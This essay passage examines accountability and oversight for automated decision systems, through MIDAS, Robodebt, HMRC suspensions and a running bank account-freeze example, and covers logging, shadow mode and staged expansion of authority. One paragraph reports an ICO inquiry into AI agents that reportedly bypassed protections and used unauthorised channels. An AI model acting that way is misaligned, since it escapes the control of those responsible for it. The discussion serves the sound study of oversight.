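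Colorado's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and cover more systems. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that they apply when a tool materially influences a decision, even if a person makes it. After an adverse decision, people can find out what part the tool played and ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, but they can't have a score or prediction corrected. A customer in Colorado could therefore correct a wrong address but might still have to persuade the company to recalculate the score.

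### How Michigan's fraud system turned silence into guilt

MIDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, began deciding fraud cases in October 2013. It compared claims with other records, such as wages reported by employers, and treated a mismatch as a sign of fraud. If a claimant didn't answer a questionnaire sent to their online mailbox, the system treated that as grounds for a fraud finding, although people who had found work had little reason to keep checking the mailbox.

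The system also searched six years of past claims, some from as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Even people who saw the questionnaire might have had to explain a week's wages from years earlier without payslips.

The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people whom MIDAS accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time, as Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports.

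At the time, Michigan law allowed penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000, before interest. The state later acknowledged that it had imposed large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

The 93% error rate covers only findings made without human review. The rate was lower where people took part, so reports that apply 93% to all of the roughly 50,000 findings overstate the number of false ones, at about 46,500. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

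The courts took years to put this right:

- In February 2017, the agency settled a lawsuit brought by a trade union, a legal centre and several of the accused. A lawyer in the case expected more than 35,000 people to have their fraud findings reversed, many of them with refunds.
- A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could receive monetary compensation, Michigan Public (2022) reports, and the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars.
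- A judge gave final approval to that settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after MIDAS started.
- Four people also sued the contractors that had designed and sold the software, and settled for 180,000 dollars, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

If the state had divided the 20 million dollars among all 40,000 people, each would have received 500 dollars before lawyers' fees. But many did not qualify. According to the AI Incident Database, only people whose pay or other assets the agency had seized on or after 9 March 2015, almost a year and a half after the system began, were eligible. That date was six months before the lawsuit, and Michigan gave people only six months to bring such claims against the state. Some people who had missed the deadline to appeal because of bad notice therefore also missed the deadline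 to claim compensation.

### Few appeals do not prove few errors

Only 8% of the Michigan fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, according to Open Minds. Anyone who looked at those results would have known that something was badly wrong. But an agency that counted appeals instead could easily have taken a small number to mean that most people accepted the findings.

The bank could make the same mistake. When all three models wrongly flag customers who have moved abroad, the bank freezes 271 accounts a day, of which 198 belong to honest customers. Suppose one in ten of these honest customers appeals. The rest may not see the message, know they can appeal, or want to appeal when it is easier to open an account elsewhere. A few fraudsters appeal as well.

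| Each day | Honest customers | Fraudsters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts the bank freezes | 198 | 73 | 271 |
| Customers who appeal | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Customers who win | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Customers who never appeal | 178 | 68 | 246 |

Although 73% of its freezes are wrong, the bank could truthfully report that it reverses fewer than 6% of them. If it required people to appeal in person at a branch and half of them gave up, the reversal rate would fall below 3%. The bank's figures would look better even though just as many honest customers had lost access to their accounts.

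The 60% success rate of appeals is not a reliable estimate of the error rate either, because people who appeal differ from those who don't. Fraudsters may not appeal, or honest customers with complicated stories may give up. The ICO's draft sensibly advises organisations to treat regular reversals as a possible sign of a faulty system, but an absence of reversals isn't evidence that the system works.

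To find out how many honest customers never appeal, the bank has to investigate freezes that nobody has challenged. If it drew 50 at random from the 246 accounts whose owners never appeal, it would expect to find about 36 honest customers, so one day's sample would be enough to reveal the problem.

### What the appeal reviewer needs to see

An appeal achieves little if the reviewer looks only at the records that led the models to the wrong result. If a customer has just moved abroad, for example, their transactions will look suspicious to a person too, and rerunning the three models would produce the same three flags.

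The ICO's draft says the reviewer should have all the data the system used and also consider the evidence the customer provides. For this customer, the useful evidence is a tenancy agreement or a confirmed change of address. Since a fraudster can forge a tenancy agreement, the reviewer should check the evidence against an independent source where she can, for example by phoning the landlord on a number she has found herself.

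The person reviewing an appeal should form a provisional view before she sees the models' output, as in a first review. The bank should also assign the appeal to someone who did not approve the original freeze, so that no reviewer has to admit her own mistake to correct it.

The draft also recommends recording how the person reviewed the decision. The most useful thing to record is the reason for a reversal, because the same reason may apply to other customers.

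### When one successful appeal should reopen other cases

Some reasons for reversing an account freeze apply to only one customer. If a man's brother lent him money for a funeral, the bank learns little about anybody else's account. Other reasons, such as a recent move abroad, would have changed the decision for many other people too. When a reviewer finds a reason of this second kind, the bank should search for every freeze it might apply to, including those nobody has appealed.

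Reviewing the other freezes can be worthwhile without proof that they were wrong. Suppose that a freeze has two days left to run on average, and that lifting it now would save an honest customer 400 euros. If a review costs 18 euros and reviewers are reliable, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 18/400, or 4.5%. When one error is confirmed and other customers share its cause, the chance of a mistake in their cases will often be above 4.5%.

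The bank wrongly freezes the accounts of 198 customers who have moved abroad each day, and each freeze lasts four days, so about 792 of these customers have frozen accounts at any time. Reviewing all their cases would cost about 14,000 euros and could prevent up to 317,000 euros of harm. Because the reviews would take 264 hours, the bank should first replace these freezes with holds on individual payments and then have reviewers work through the cases.

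The bank should also notify customers whose freezes have already ended, because they may have losses to recover. In Michigan, the agency used its software to search six years of old claims for fraud. It could have searched similarly for its own mistakes, but tens of thousands of people had to wait for lawsuits and a state review.

### Repairing the losses that follow

Unfreezing an account does not undo everything the freeze caused. The account holder's payment to the car dealer bounced, so the dealer may have sold the car to someone else and kept the 400-euro deposit. A missed rent payment can lead to a late fee, and a missed loan payment to a mark on a credit record. If the bank told a fraud-prevention database or another bank about its suspicion, other banks may refuse to open an account for him.

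The bank therefore needs a list of everything a freeze triggers, so that reversing the freeze also starts the corrections. It should resend the stopped payments, refund its own charges, and ask every organisation that received the fraud marker to delete it. It should also offer the customer a letter telling the landlord or lender that the bank was at fault. The customer should be able to claim other losses with ordinary evidence, such as the dealer's receipt for the deposit.

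The bank also needs to correct its records. If the account keeps the label "confirmed fraud", a future model trained on those records may learn to treat selling a car as a sign of fraud.

Repair has limits, particularly when it comes late. A refund in 2024 can't restore a home that somebody lost in 2015 because the state seized their wages. Fast notice is cheaper for everyone because it prevents many of these losses.

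### Do notice and suspension help fraudsters?

A bank might object that these measures help criminals. A thief who is notified promptly can destroy evidence or warn accomplices. If the message gives reasons, he learns how to avoid the next flag, and if an appeal suspends the freeze, he will appeal so that he can empty the account. Anti-money-laundering laws can also forbid a bank from revealing that it has reported a customer to the authorities.

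The risk of helping fraudsters is a weak reason to hide a freeze from the customer. A fraudster finds out as soon as a payment fails, so silence mainly harms honest customers. The risk is a stronger reason to withhold detailed explanations. If the bank revealed that it flags money that leaves an account within three hours, money mules would wait for four. But it can name the suspicious transfer, which the customer already knows about, without revealing the time limit or how much weight the models give it. The EU Court's suggestion of explaining what would have changed the result is in tension with keeping such details secret, and the bank may have to ask the authority or a court how much it can withhold.

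The UK's *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, contains a good compromise for cases where the police and other law-enforcement bodies need secrecy. They can withhold the four safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing a criminal investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The provision doesn't cover banks, but a bank could apply the same principle by reviewing a freeze without waiting for an appeal whenever it can't explain the freeze to the customer.

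The bank can suspend part of the freeze on request, though suspending all of it would be reckless. Suppose it lets every customer who appeals spend 100 euros while a reviewer takes a day to decide, and that this spares each honest customer 150 euros of harm. If everyone appealed, the 73 fraudsters would cost the bank 7,300 euros a day. If the models share the error about customers abroad, the allowance would spare the 198 honest customers 29,700 euros in total. If the models' errors are independent, it would spare the one or two honest customers less than 200 euros in total, so the net loss would be about 7,100 euros a day. The allowance is therefore worthwhile if the bank thinks there is more than about a 24% chance that its models share the error.

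A narrower suspension would give criminals even less. The bank could keep the disputed 8,000 euros locked and release only the balance from before that money arrived. If a thief might have taken over the account, the bank could allow payments only to a landlord or energy supplier that the customer has paid for months. The customer's rent would still go out, and the thief would gain little from it.

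## Who is responsible, and what records they need

When a reviewer at a bank freezes a customer's account, the customer can ask her why. If software freezes it automatically, nobody has considered his case, so nobody can give their own reasons for the decision. The freeze still results from earlier choices by people at the bank, who allowed software to freeze accounts, chose the models, set the threshold and accepted that some freezes would be wrong. Somebody could also have stopped the system before it froze his account.

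The customer can't find out who made each choice about the system, and after a year the bank may not know either. The bank should therefore name the person responsible for each choice before the system starts.

### An owner for each choice

The bank's list might look like this, with invented names:

| Choice | Owner | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Letting software freeze accounts | Ilse Brandt, board member | Approve this use for one year at a time, and answer for the system as a whole |
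| Choosing the models | Tom Okker, head of fraud models | Test the panel for shared errors before launch and after every update |
| Setting the action threshold | Marga Duin, head of fraud operations | Record the costs behind the 98%, including costs to customers |
| Accepting the expected number of wrongful freezes | Joost Rive, chief risk officer | State the number in advance, and have investigators check a sample of freezes against it |
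| Stopping the system | The duty manager named on the day's rota | Disconnect the freeze command when something looks wrong, without asking permission |

An organisation is most likely to leave out Rive's duty. Even if the models' errors are independent, the bank will wrongly freeze about 1.2 accounts a day, or 450 a year. If nobody has agreed to that number, the bank can treat each wrongful freeze as an unlucky exception.

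The list also helps the bank find out what went wrong. Suppose it discovers it has been freezing the accounts of 198 customers abroad every day. If Okker never tested for shared errors, he neglected his duty. If he found the problem and Rive accepted it, Rive has to defend 198 wrongful freezes a day. If both men honestly expected only one or two wrongful freezes a day, a duty manager should still have questioned the 271 unanimous flags a day, if the bank had told her to expect about 74.

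Dividing responsibility among five people lets each of them blame the others, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. Brandt therefore answers for the whole system as well as for her own choice.

### The moral crumple zone

Without such a list, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

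One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to judge the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident.

Rules can also place responsibility for a failure on the human operator. Under the American certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to a crew who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They misunderstood the situation, and all 228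 people on board died.

Operators in a crumple zone are not always blameless. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and both the safety driver and Uber had contributed to the death. American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

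Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians had seen an error message indicating that the machine had not delivered the dose, but the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that timing mattered, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A bank customer complains the same day, before anyone has examined the models, so the call centre will probably blame whoever's name is on the screen.

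The supervisor who approves freezes in lists of 50 fits Elish's description for most of the 489 wrongful freezes she approves each day. With 12 seconds per account, she could not have found them, however careful she was.

She could still have refused to approve files she had not read. It is fair to blame her for approving them if she knew how often the flags were wrong and could have refused without risking her job. Her manager bears more of the blame because he set the pace at which she worked. The EDPS warns organisations against adding a person to a process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

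### When a named approver makes a system safer

Naming the person who gives an approval can still help. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since nobody can hold a machine accountable in the same way. Someone who expects to explain a decision has a reason to ask questions before making it, and may refuse to approve an untested system.

Holding an approver responsible works only if she can act on her worries. A supervisor who has no time to open the files can't, even if she fears blame. A reviewer with 20 minutes and the whole file can do much more, and so can someone who has a day to decide whether to approve a single large, irreversible action.

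Brandt is in the best position to prevent wrongful freezes because she has weeks to decide, can demand test results and can say no. If the risk of public blame led her to ask for a test of shared errors before launch, she could prevent 198 wrongful freezes a day. The bank should also hold her accountable for fraud that the system could have stopped, or her safest choice would be to reject every system.

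### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people without using any AI model. It began in 2015 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, some from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The main error was a simple calculation called income averaging.

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had figures for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight from July to December, 13,000 in total, and then stopped work and claimed a benefit until June. Averaging gives 500 dollars for every fortnight of the year. She truthfully reported no earnings for the 13 fortnights on the benefit, but the scheme would treat 500 dollars in each as undeclared and claim that she owed money. Austaxpolicy notes that students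 were especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Staff had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. From July 2016, an online system applied it on a much larger scale. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the later royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when this system calculated debts and notified people of them. By Christmas, the system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

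The scheme also reversed the burden of proof by making recipients disprove a debt, often with payslips and bank statements from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have demanded those documents itself. In the department's own pilots, about 60% of the 2,600 people included did not respond when it tried to contact them. As in Michigan, treating silence as grounds for a debt was bound to produce debts for many people who owed nothing.

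Officials had plenty of warning. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the main ones:

- In 2014, the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% differed. The figure includes small differences, but it showed that averaging rarely gave the right amount.
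- Also in 2014, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. Another official there strongly advised against the plan in January 2015.
- Human Services then removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its proposal. The version that reached cabinet stated that there would be no change in how the government assessed income.
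- Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017.

In 2017, after heavy public criticism, the government required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging income. This did not solve the problem, because the person doing it was still using an unlawful method. The government did not stop basing debts solely on averaged income until November 2019.

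The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) placed most of the responsibility on ministers and senior officials. Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, had received a document stating that the plan needed new legislation. The commission found that he allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the later proposal contradicted this. It found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. She described her silence as an oversight. The commission also found that Mark Withnell, one of her senior officials, deliberately set out to mislead cabinet, and that Alan Tudge, the human services minister when the scheme was criticised in 2017, abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage complaints. Morrison and Tudge rejected the findings against them.

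Robodebt is therefore another exception to the moral crumple zone. A slow investigation probably helped here too, since the commission worked for almost a year and could read the officials' emails.

The repayments have taken even longer. In 2020, the government cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and said it would refund about 721 million Australian dollars. It also settled a class action that year and agreed to pay 112 million dollars in compensation. When a federal judge approved the settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars in a claim that relied on evidence the commission uncovered.

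The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle. But in April 2026, an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained that there was still no consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and that people who challenge some newer automated assessments can only have the system run again. Carney is more favourable in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, arguing that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the political and structural causes of such schemes.

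Robodebt's missing records concerned the averaging rule itself. Perfect records of individual cases would not have exposed the flaw, because they would have shown a program dividing annual income correctly. Officials from the two departments discussed the plan at meetings without minutes, and Campbell never received a written report on the pilots. In January 2017, an acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging, and the commission found that Campbell had the work stopped. The commission recommended that officials document the assumptions behind such schemes and either finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

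### What the law asks of suppliers, deployers and operators

When a bank buys a model from another company, the law generally divides responsibility for the model's mistakes between the supplier and the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system (here, the bank). The employee who operates the system has fewer duties than either.

Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers must design high-risk systems to record events automatically. Deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A deployer that gave an overseer 12 seconds per case would therefore have trouble blaming her. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the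 authorities and suspend use of the system. These duties start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and may not cover the bank's fraud models.

Six months is a short time to keep a log. A customer whose bank froze his account might discover a year later that another bank had refused him a mortgage because of an old fraud marker. If the first bank had deleted the log by then, neither he nor that bank could establish why it froze the account.

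Data protection law already applies to the bank and assigns the main responsibility to the controller, the organisation with overall control over why and how personal data is used. A supplier that only processes data on the bank's instructions is a processor and has narrower duties. ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* explains that organisations must also be able to show that they comply, which is hard to do without records. After the SCHUFA judgment, a supplier may be making a decision itself if the bank draws strongly on its score. If both companies share responsibility for a breach of the EU's GDPR, the customer can claim his full loss from either one, which can then recover the other's share.

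The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. The new version explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

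The directive will rarely help someone whose account was frozen. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed rent payment or a lost deposit. It matters much more for software that brakes a car or controls a drug pump.

It also makes records more valuable. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the manufacturer may contest this. A manufacturer that keeps no logs could therefore find it harder to defend a product that worked correctly.

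AI agents that choose their own steps make it harder to trace an action back to a person. But on 8 October 2026, Richard Nevinson, director of technology regulation at the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had been asking AI companies about agents that reportedly bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels. Its position is reasonable, because whoever gave the agent its access could have limited it.

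The statement created no new duty. On the same day, the regulator opened a call for evidence that is not binding but will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The regulator asked how organisations log an agent's identity alongside its actions, and what developers should tell deployers so that they can settle who is responsible. Rijo (2026) counted these among 30 requests in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*.

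### A record of one frozen account

Suppose all three of the bank's models flag the customer who sold his car. A useful record of the case would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Account ending 4417, 9 March |
| Inputs at the time | 12:04: received 8,000 euros from a first-time payer. 14:04: asked to send 7,600 euros to a new payee. Payment categories version 31, installed that morning |
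| Models and votes | Model A, version 4.2: flag. Model B, version 2.9: flag. Model C, version 7.1: flag. None saw another's answer |
| Probability of fraud | 98.3%, estimated from investigated unanimous flags |
| Threshold | 98%, rule version 12, set by Marga Duin, expires 30 June |
| Action | Software froze the account and stopped the 7,600-euro payment at 14:05 |
| Human review before the action | None |
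| Notice | Text message at 14:05 with the reasons and a phone number |
| Review on appeal | Reviewer R. Sand, 14:45 to 15:05. Saw the inputs, the branch note and the sale contract, and recorded a provisional view before seeing the votes |
| Reversal | 15:06. Genuine car sale. Sand lifted the freeze, resent the payment and removed the fraud label |
| Related cases | 14 other car sellers frozen since the category update, all sent for review |

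The entry "None" protects the staff, because a form that automatically inserted the name of whoever was on duty would make that person appear to have approved a freeze they never saw. For the supervisor who approves lists, the same row should record that she had ten minutes for 50 accounts and saw only names and scores, so that anyone investigating a complaint can tell she had no real chance to catch the mistake.

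The record has to store the inputs themselves, because a link to the customer's file would show whatever the file contains today. It also needs the models' version numbers, because models change too. Here the version numbers show that all three models used the same new payment categories, which is probably why they made the same mistake and how the bank found the other 14 sellers. If a supplier runs a model on its own computers, the contract should require the supplier to tell the bank whenever the version changes.

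The bank should also make the log tamper-evident, so that nobody can change an entry undetected after a complaint. A common method is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes "None" to a reviewer's name, that entry's code no longer matches, and neither do the codes that follow. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every code, so the bank should send the latest one to an outside auditor every day.

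The log should also include votes on accounts that stayed open, because the bank can't study missed cases or compare the models' errors without them. Three votes on each of 10,000 accounts make 30,000 votes a day, which is little data to store.

Each freeze record should also link to a file on the rule that caused the freeze. For version 12, that file would include Okker's tests for shared errors, the number of wrongful freezes Rive accepted, Brandt's approval, and any objections from staff or lawyers, including unfinished legal advice. The bank should keep both the record and the file for as long as a customer could bring a claim. Because most of the records describe people who did nothing wrong, the bank should restrict who can read them and delete them afterwards.

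## Moving from advice to automatic action, and back

The file on the bank's freezing rule should also include the evidence that persuaded people to let software freeze accounts. The most readily available evidence will be the record from when the models only flagged accounts for reviewers. If reviewers have worked from those flags for a year and wrongly frozen almost nobody's account, letting the software freeze flagged accounts automatically looks like a small step.

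### Why a good record as an adviser is not enough

Suppose the bank has sent every unanimous flag to excellent reviewers, and all three models tend to flag honest customers who are abroad. Each day the reviewers open 271 files, freeze 73 fraudulent accounts and clear 198 honest customers, so the bank's record shows no wrongful freezes. If the bank then removes the reviewers and freezes accounts automatically, it will wrongly freeze the accounts of all 198 honest customers on the first day.

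Counting the cleared files would reveal this problem in advance, but corrections are harder to spot when reviewers change a proposal instead of rejecting it. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query an agent proposes, but only after correcting its time range or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat the errors if it ran the queries without review. At the bank, a reviewer might routinely change "freeze the account" to "hold the payment" and still tick "agreed".

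Human review can also be skipped by accident. According to the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), the chat platform's moderation system mistook harmless images, such as spreadsheets and chessboards, for harmful content, and the flags bypassed human review. A reviewer would easily have recognised a chessboard. The wrongful bans ran from May to July 2026.

### Shadow mode

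Before the software freezes anything, the bank should run it in shadow mode, in which it records what it would have done but can't act, while staff handle the cases as before. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for smaller companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in a first project, partly because it exposes employees' unrecorded correction work.

Shadow mode also finds faults that tests on prepared cases miss. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the output of an AI agent system for fabricated text. On its first live run in shadow mode, a rule against repeated boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm.

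*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI systems that control a physical body. Shadow running detected 40% of the faults found before activation, and tests in an isolated environment detected the other 60%. The isolated tests missed every fault in how the software retried failed actions, because those faults depended on live timing.

Because shadow mode freezes nothing, it can't show how customers react, whether the notices arrive or whether the freeze command works. The bank will learn those things only when it starts to act, which is a reason to start small.

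### Comparing the software with people who haven't seen its answer

The bank needs something to compare the shadow decisions with. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) proposes having a person decide each case without seeing the AI's decision, and counting every disagreement as a case that needs a human. The organisation would deploy the system only if the share of cases in which the person and the AI agree reaches a target.

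Hiding the AI's decision from the person is right, because automation bias would otherwise inflate the agreement rate. But agreement is a poor target when the event is rare, since a program that never flagged anyone would agree with a perfect investigator on 99% of the bank's accounts. The procedure also counts a case as correct when the person and the AI both get it wrong. The bank should compare the shadow decisions with investigated accounts, as in its test for shared errors, and count wrongful freezes and missed cases separately.

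Meta compares its content moderation models with its most experienced reviewers. It says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it deploys a model only after it consistently outperforms current methods. That is a sensible minimum, but a model can outperform a poor process and still perform poorly. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than human staff. At that rate, if the staff would have wrongly banned 1,000 people, the AI would still wrongly ban 870.

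### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose investigators check n randomly chosen freezes and find none wrongful. If the true share of wrongful freezes is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest error rate consistent with the sample at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The approximation works well when n is above 30.

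| Freezes audited, none wrongful | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 150 clean cases support the claim that under 2% of freezes are wrongful, which matches the bank's 98% action threshold. The monitor's 26 clean days are weaker evidence, because it could still raise a false alarm on about 11% of days. Since it raised no alarms, those days also don't show whether it catches real fabrications.

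A system that meets the bank's standard will usually fail the 150-case test. If errors are independent, 1.7% of unanimous flags are wrong, so 150 of them would contain 2.6 wrongful freezes on average, and would contain none only about 8% of the time. To pass four times in five, the system would need an error rate of about 0.15%, less than a tenth of what the standard allows.

A failed test of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the system is bad. The bank should follow it with a larger test that tolerates a few errors, which would take around 4,000 investigated flags. It should not repeat the small test until the system passes, because a system with an error rate of exactly 2% passes a single test only 5% of the time but has a 45% chance of passing at least once in twelve monthly attempts. The bank should fix the sample size and the number of attempts before it starts.

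The bank should also spread the sample over time. At 74 unanimous flags a day, it could collect 150 in about two days, but a sample from two days in March would be a poor guide to flags raised at Christmas.

Showing that no more than 1 freeze in 10,000 is wrongful would take 30,000 cases without a wrongful freeze, or more than 400 days of unanimous flags. Jarmak concludes that when a deployment produces too few cases, an action's own record, however clean, can't justify giving it wider authority. In that case, a person should permanently keep the decision over irreversible actions with wide effects.

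### Acting on a small share of cases

After shadow mode, the bank could widen the software's authority in this order:

1. Hold single payments for a random 5% of customers when one model flags them, and have a reviewer check every hold the same day.
2. Extend the holds to a quarter of customers, then to all of them.
3. Freeze accounts on a random 5% of unanimous flags, and have investigators check every freeze.
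4. Widen the freezes in steps, each with its own audit.

At the first step, the software would hold about 29 payments a day. Around 25 would belong to honest customers, and holding those would cost about 500 euros in total. Checking all the held payments would take one reviewer little more than a day. The customers included in this step should be chosen at random, because results from one quiet branch might not apply elsewhere.

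At the third step, the bank would freeze about four accounts a day and need about six weeks to reach 150. A large fault would show much sooner. For example, if all three models wrongly flag customers who are abroad, about 14 of the day's unanimous flags would fall in the 5%, and 10 of those would belong to honest people.

*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) sets out a similar sequence for controls on AI agents, in which coverage expands only once the team understands the differences from existing practice, the load on reviewers and how to handle incidents. It treats reviewers' capacity as part of the control system, since overloaded teams approve mechanically or bypass the check. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) calls for a review before each increase in authority to establish, among other things, which of the system's commands make changes and what triggers a reversal.

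Some engineers who use Claude Code's auto mode divide authority by type of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a page from the product's maker, describes one engineer who goes back to checking each step by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, and another who does not let auto mode send messages to other people. These limits are personal judgements, not measured thresholds, but both apply where a mistake would affect outsiders.

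### Child Benefit suspensions in Britain

HMRC, the UK tax authority, began using travel records to find Child Benefit claimants who seemed to have moved abroad. With some exceptions, families must live in the UK to receive the benefit. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes how the attempt to scale up these checks went wrong between the pilot and the rollout.

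HMRC knew the records were unreliable, because they could include cancelled trips. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records first and removed 527 of 4,183 matches, mostly people who were evidently still working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible.

The experienced staff were not available for the rollout in August 2025. HMRC judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. Staff made this decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment, and no senior official was responsible for the project. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It later confirmed that 59% of them were eligible and 38% were ineligible.

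HMRC told the auditors that its staff made each suspension, so the action was not strictly automatic. But HMRC stopped payments before asking the claimant, and it had removed the human check that had produced the pilot's good results.

The missing check explains only part of the difference. The travel search covered five years instead of the pilot's 12 months, and HMRC noticed this only afterwards because the share of claimants matched looked the same. HMRC also began to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. The 59% may therefore overstate how many honest families were affected.

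HMRC started slowly, opening about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks. But claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC increased the weekly number more than fivefold before most of those cases could have produced a result. Around mid-October it realised that it had to act. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, the most of any week, and stopped only at the end of the month. A written condition for stopping could have spared many of those families an enquiry.

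The second rollout, in March 2026, was much more careful. HMRC restored the payroll check and gave claimants a month to reply before suspending anything. It opened 50 new enquiries a week at first, then 100 from late April, and a separate team checked every case. HMRC's chief executive wrote to Parliament that volumes stayed low "until we had assurance" that the changes worked (Marks, 2026). The letter gives no error rate that would have counted as assurance.

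It reports that almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July were ineligible. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 cases by then, and those that close first can be unrepresentative. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% in February because ineligible claims took longer to confirm. An organisation that expands a rollout in steps should wait for the results of nearly all the cases in one step before starting the next.

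### An AI system that clears skin lesions

In England, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows health service hospitals to use DERM, which assesses photographs of suspected skin cancer, while they collect further evidence. DERM can identify harmless lesions by itself or with a second read by a dermatologist. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, a site can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence" in how it has introduced the system.

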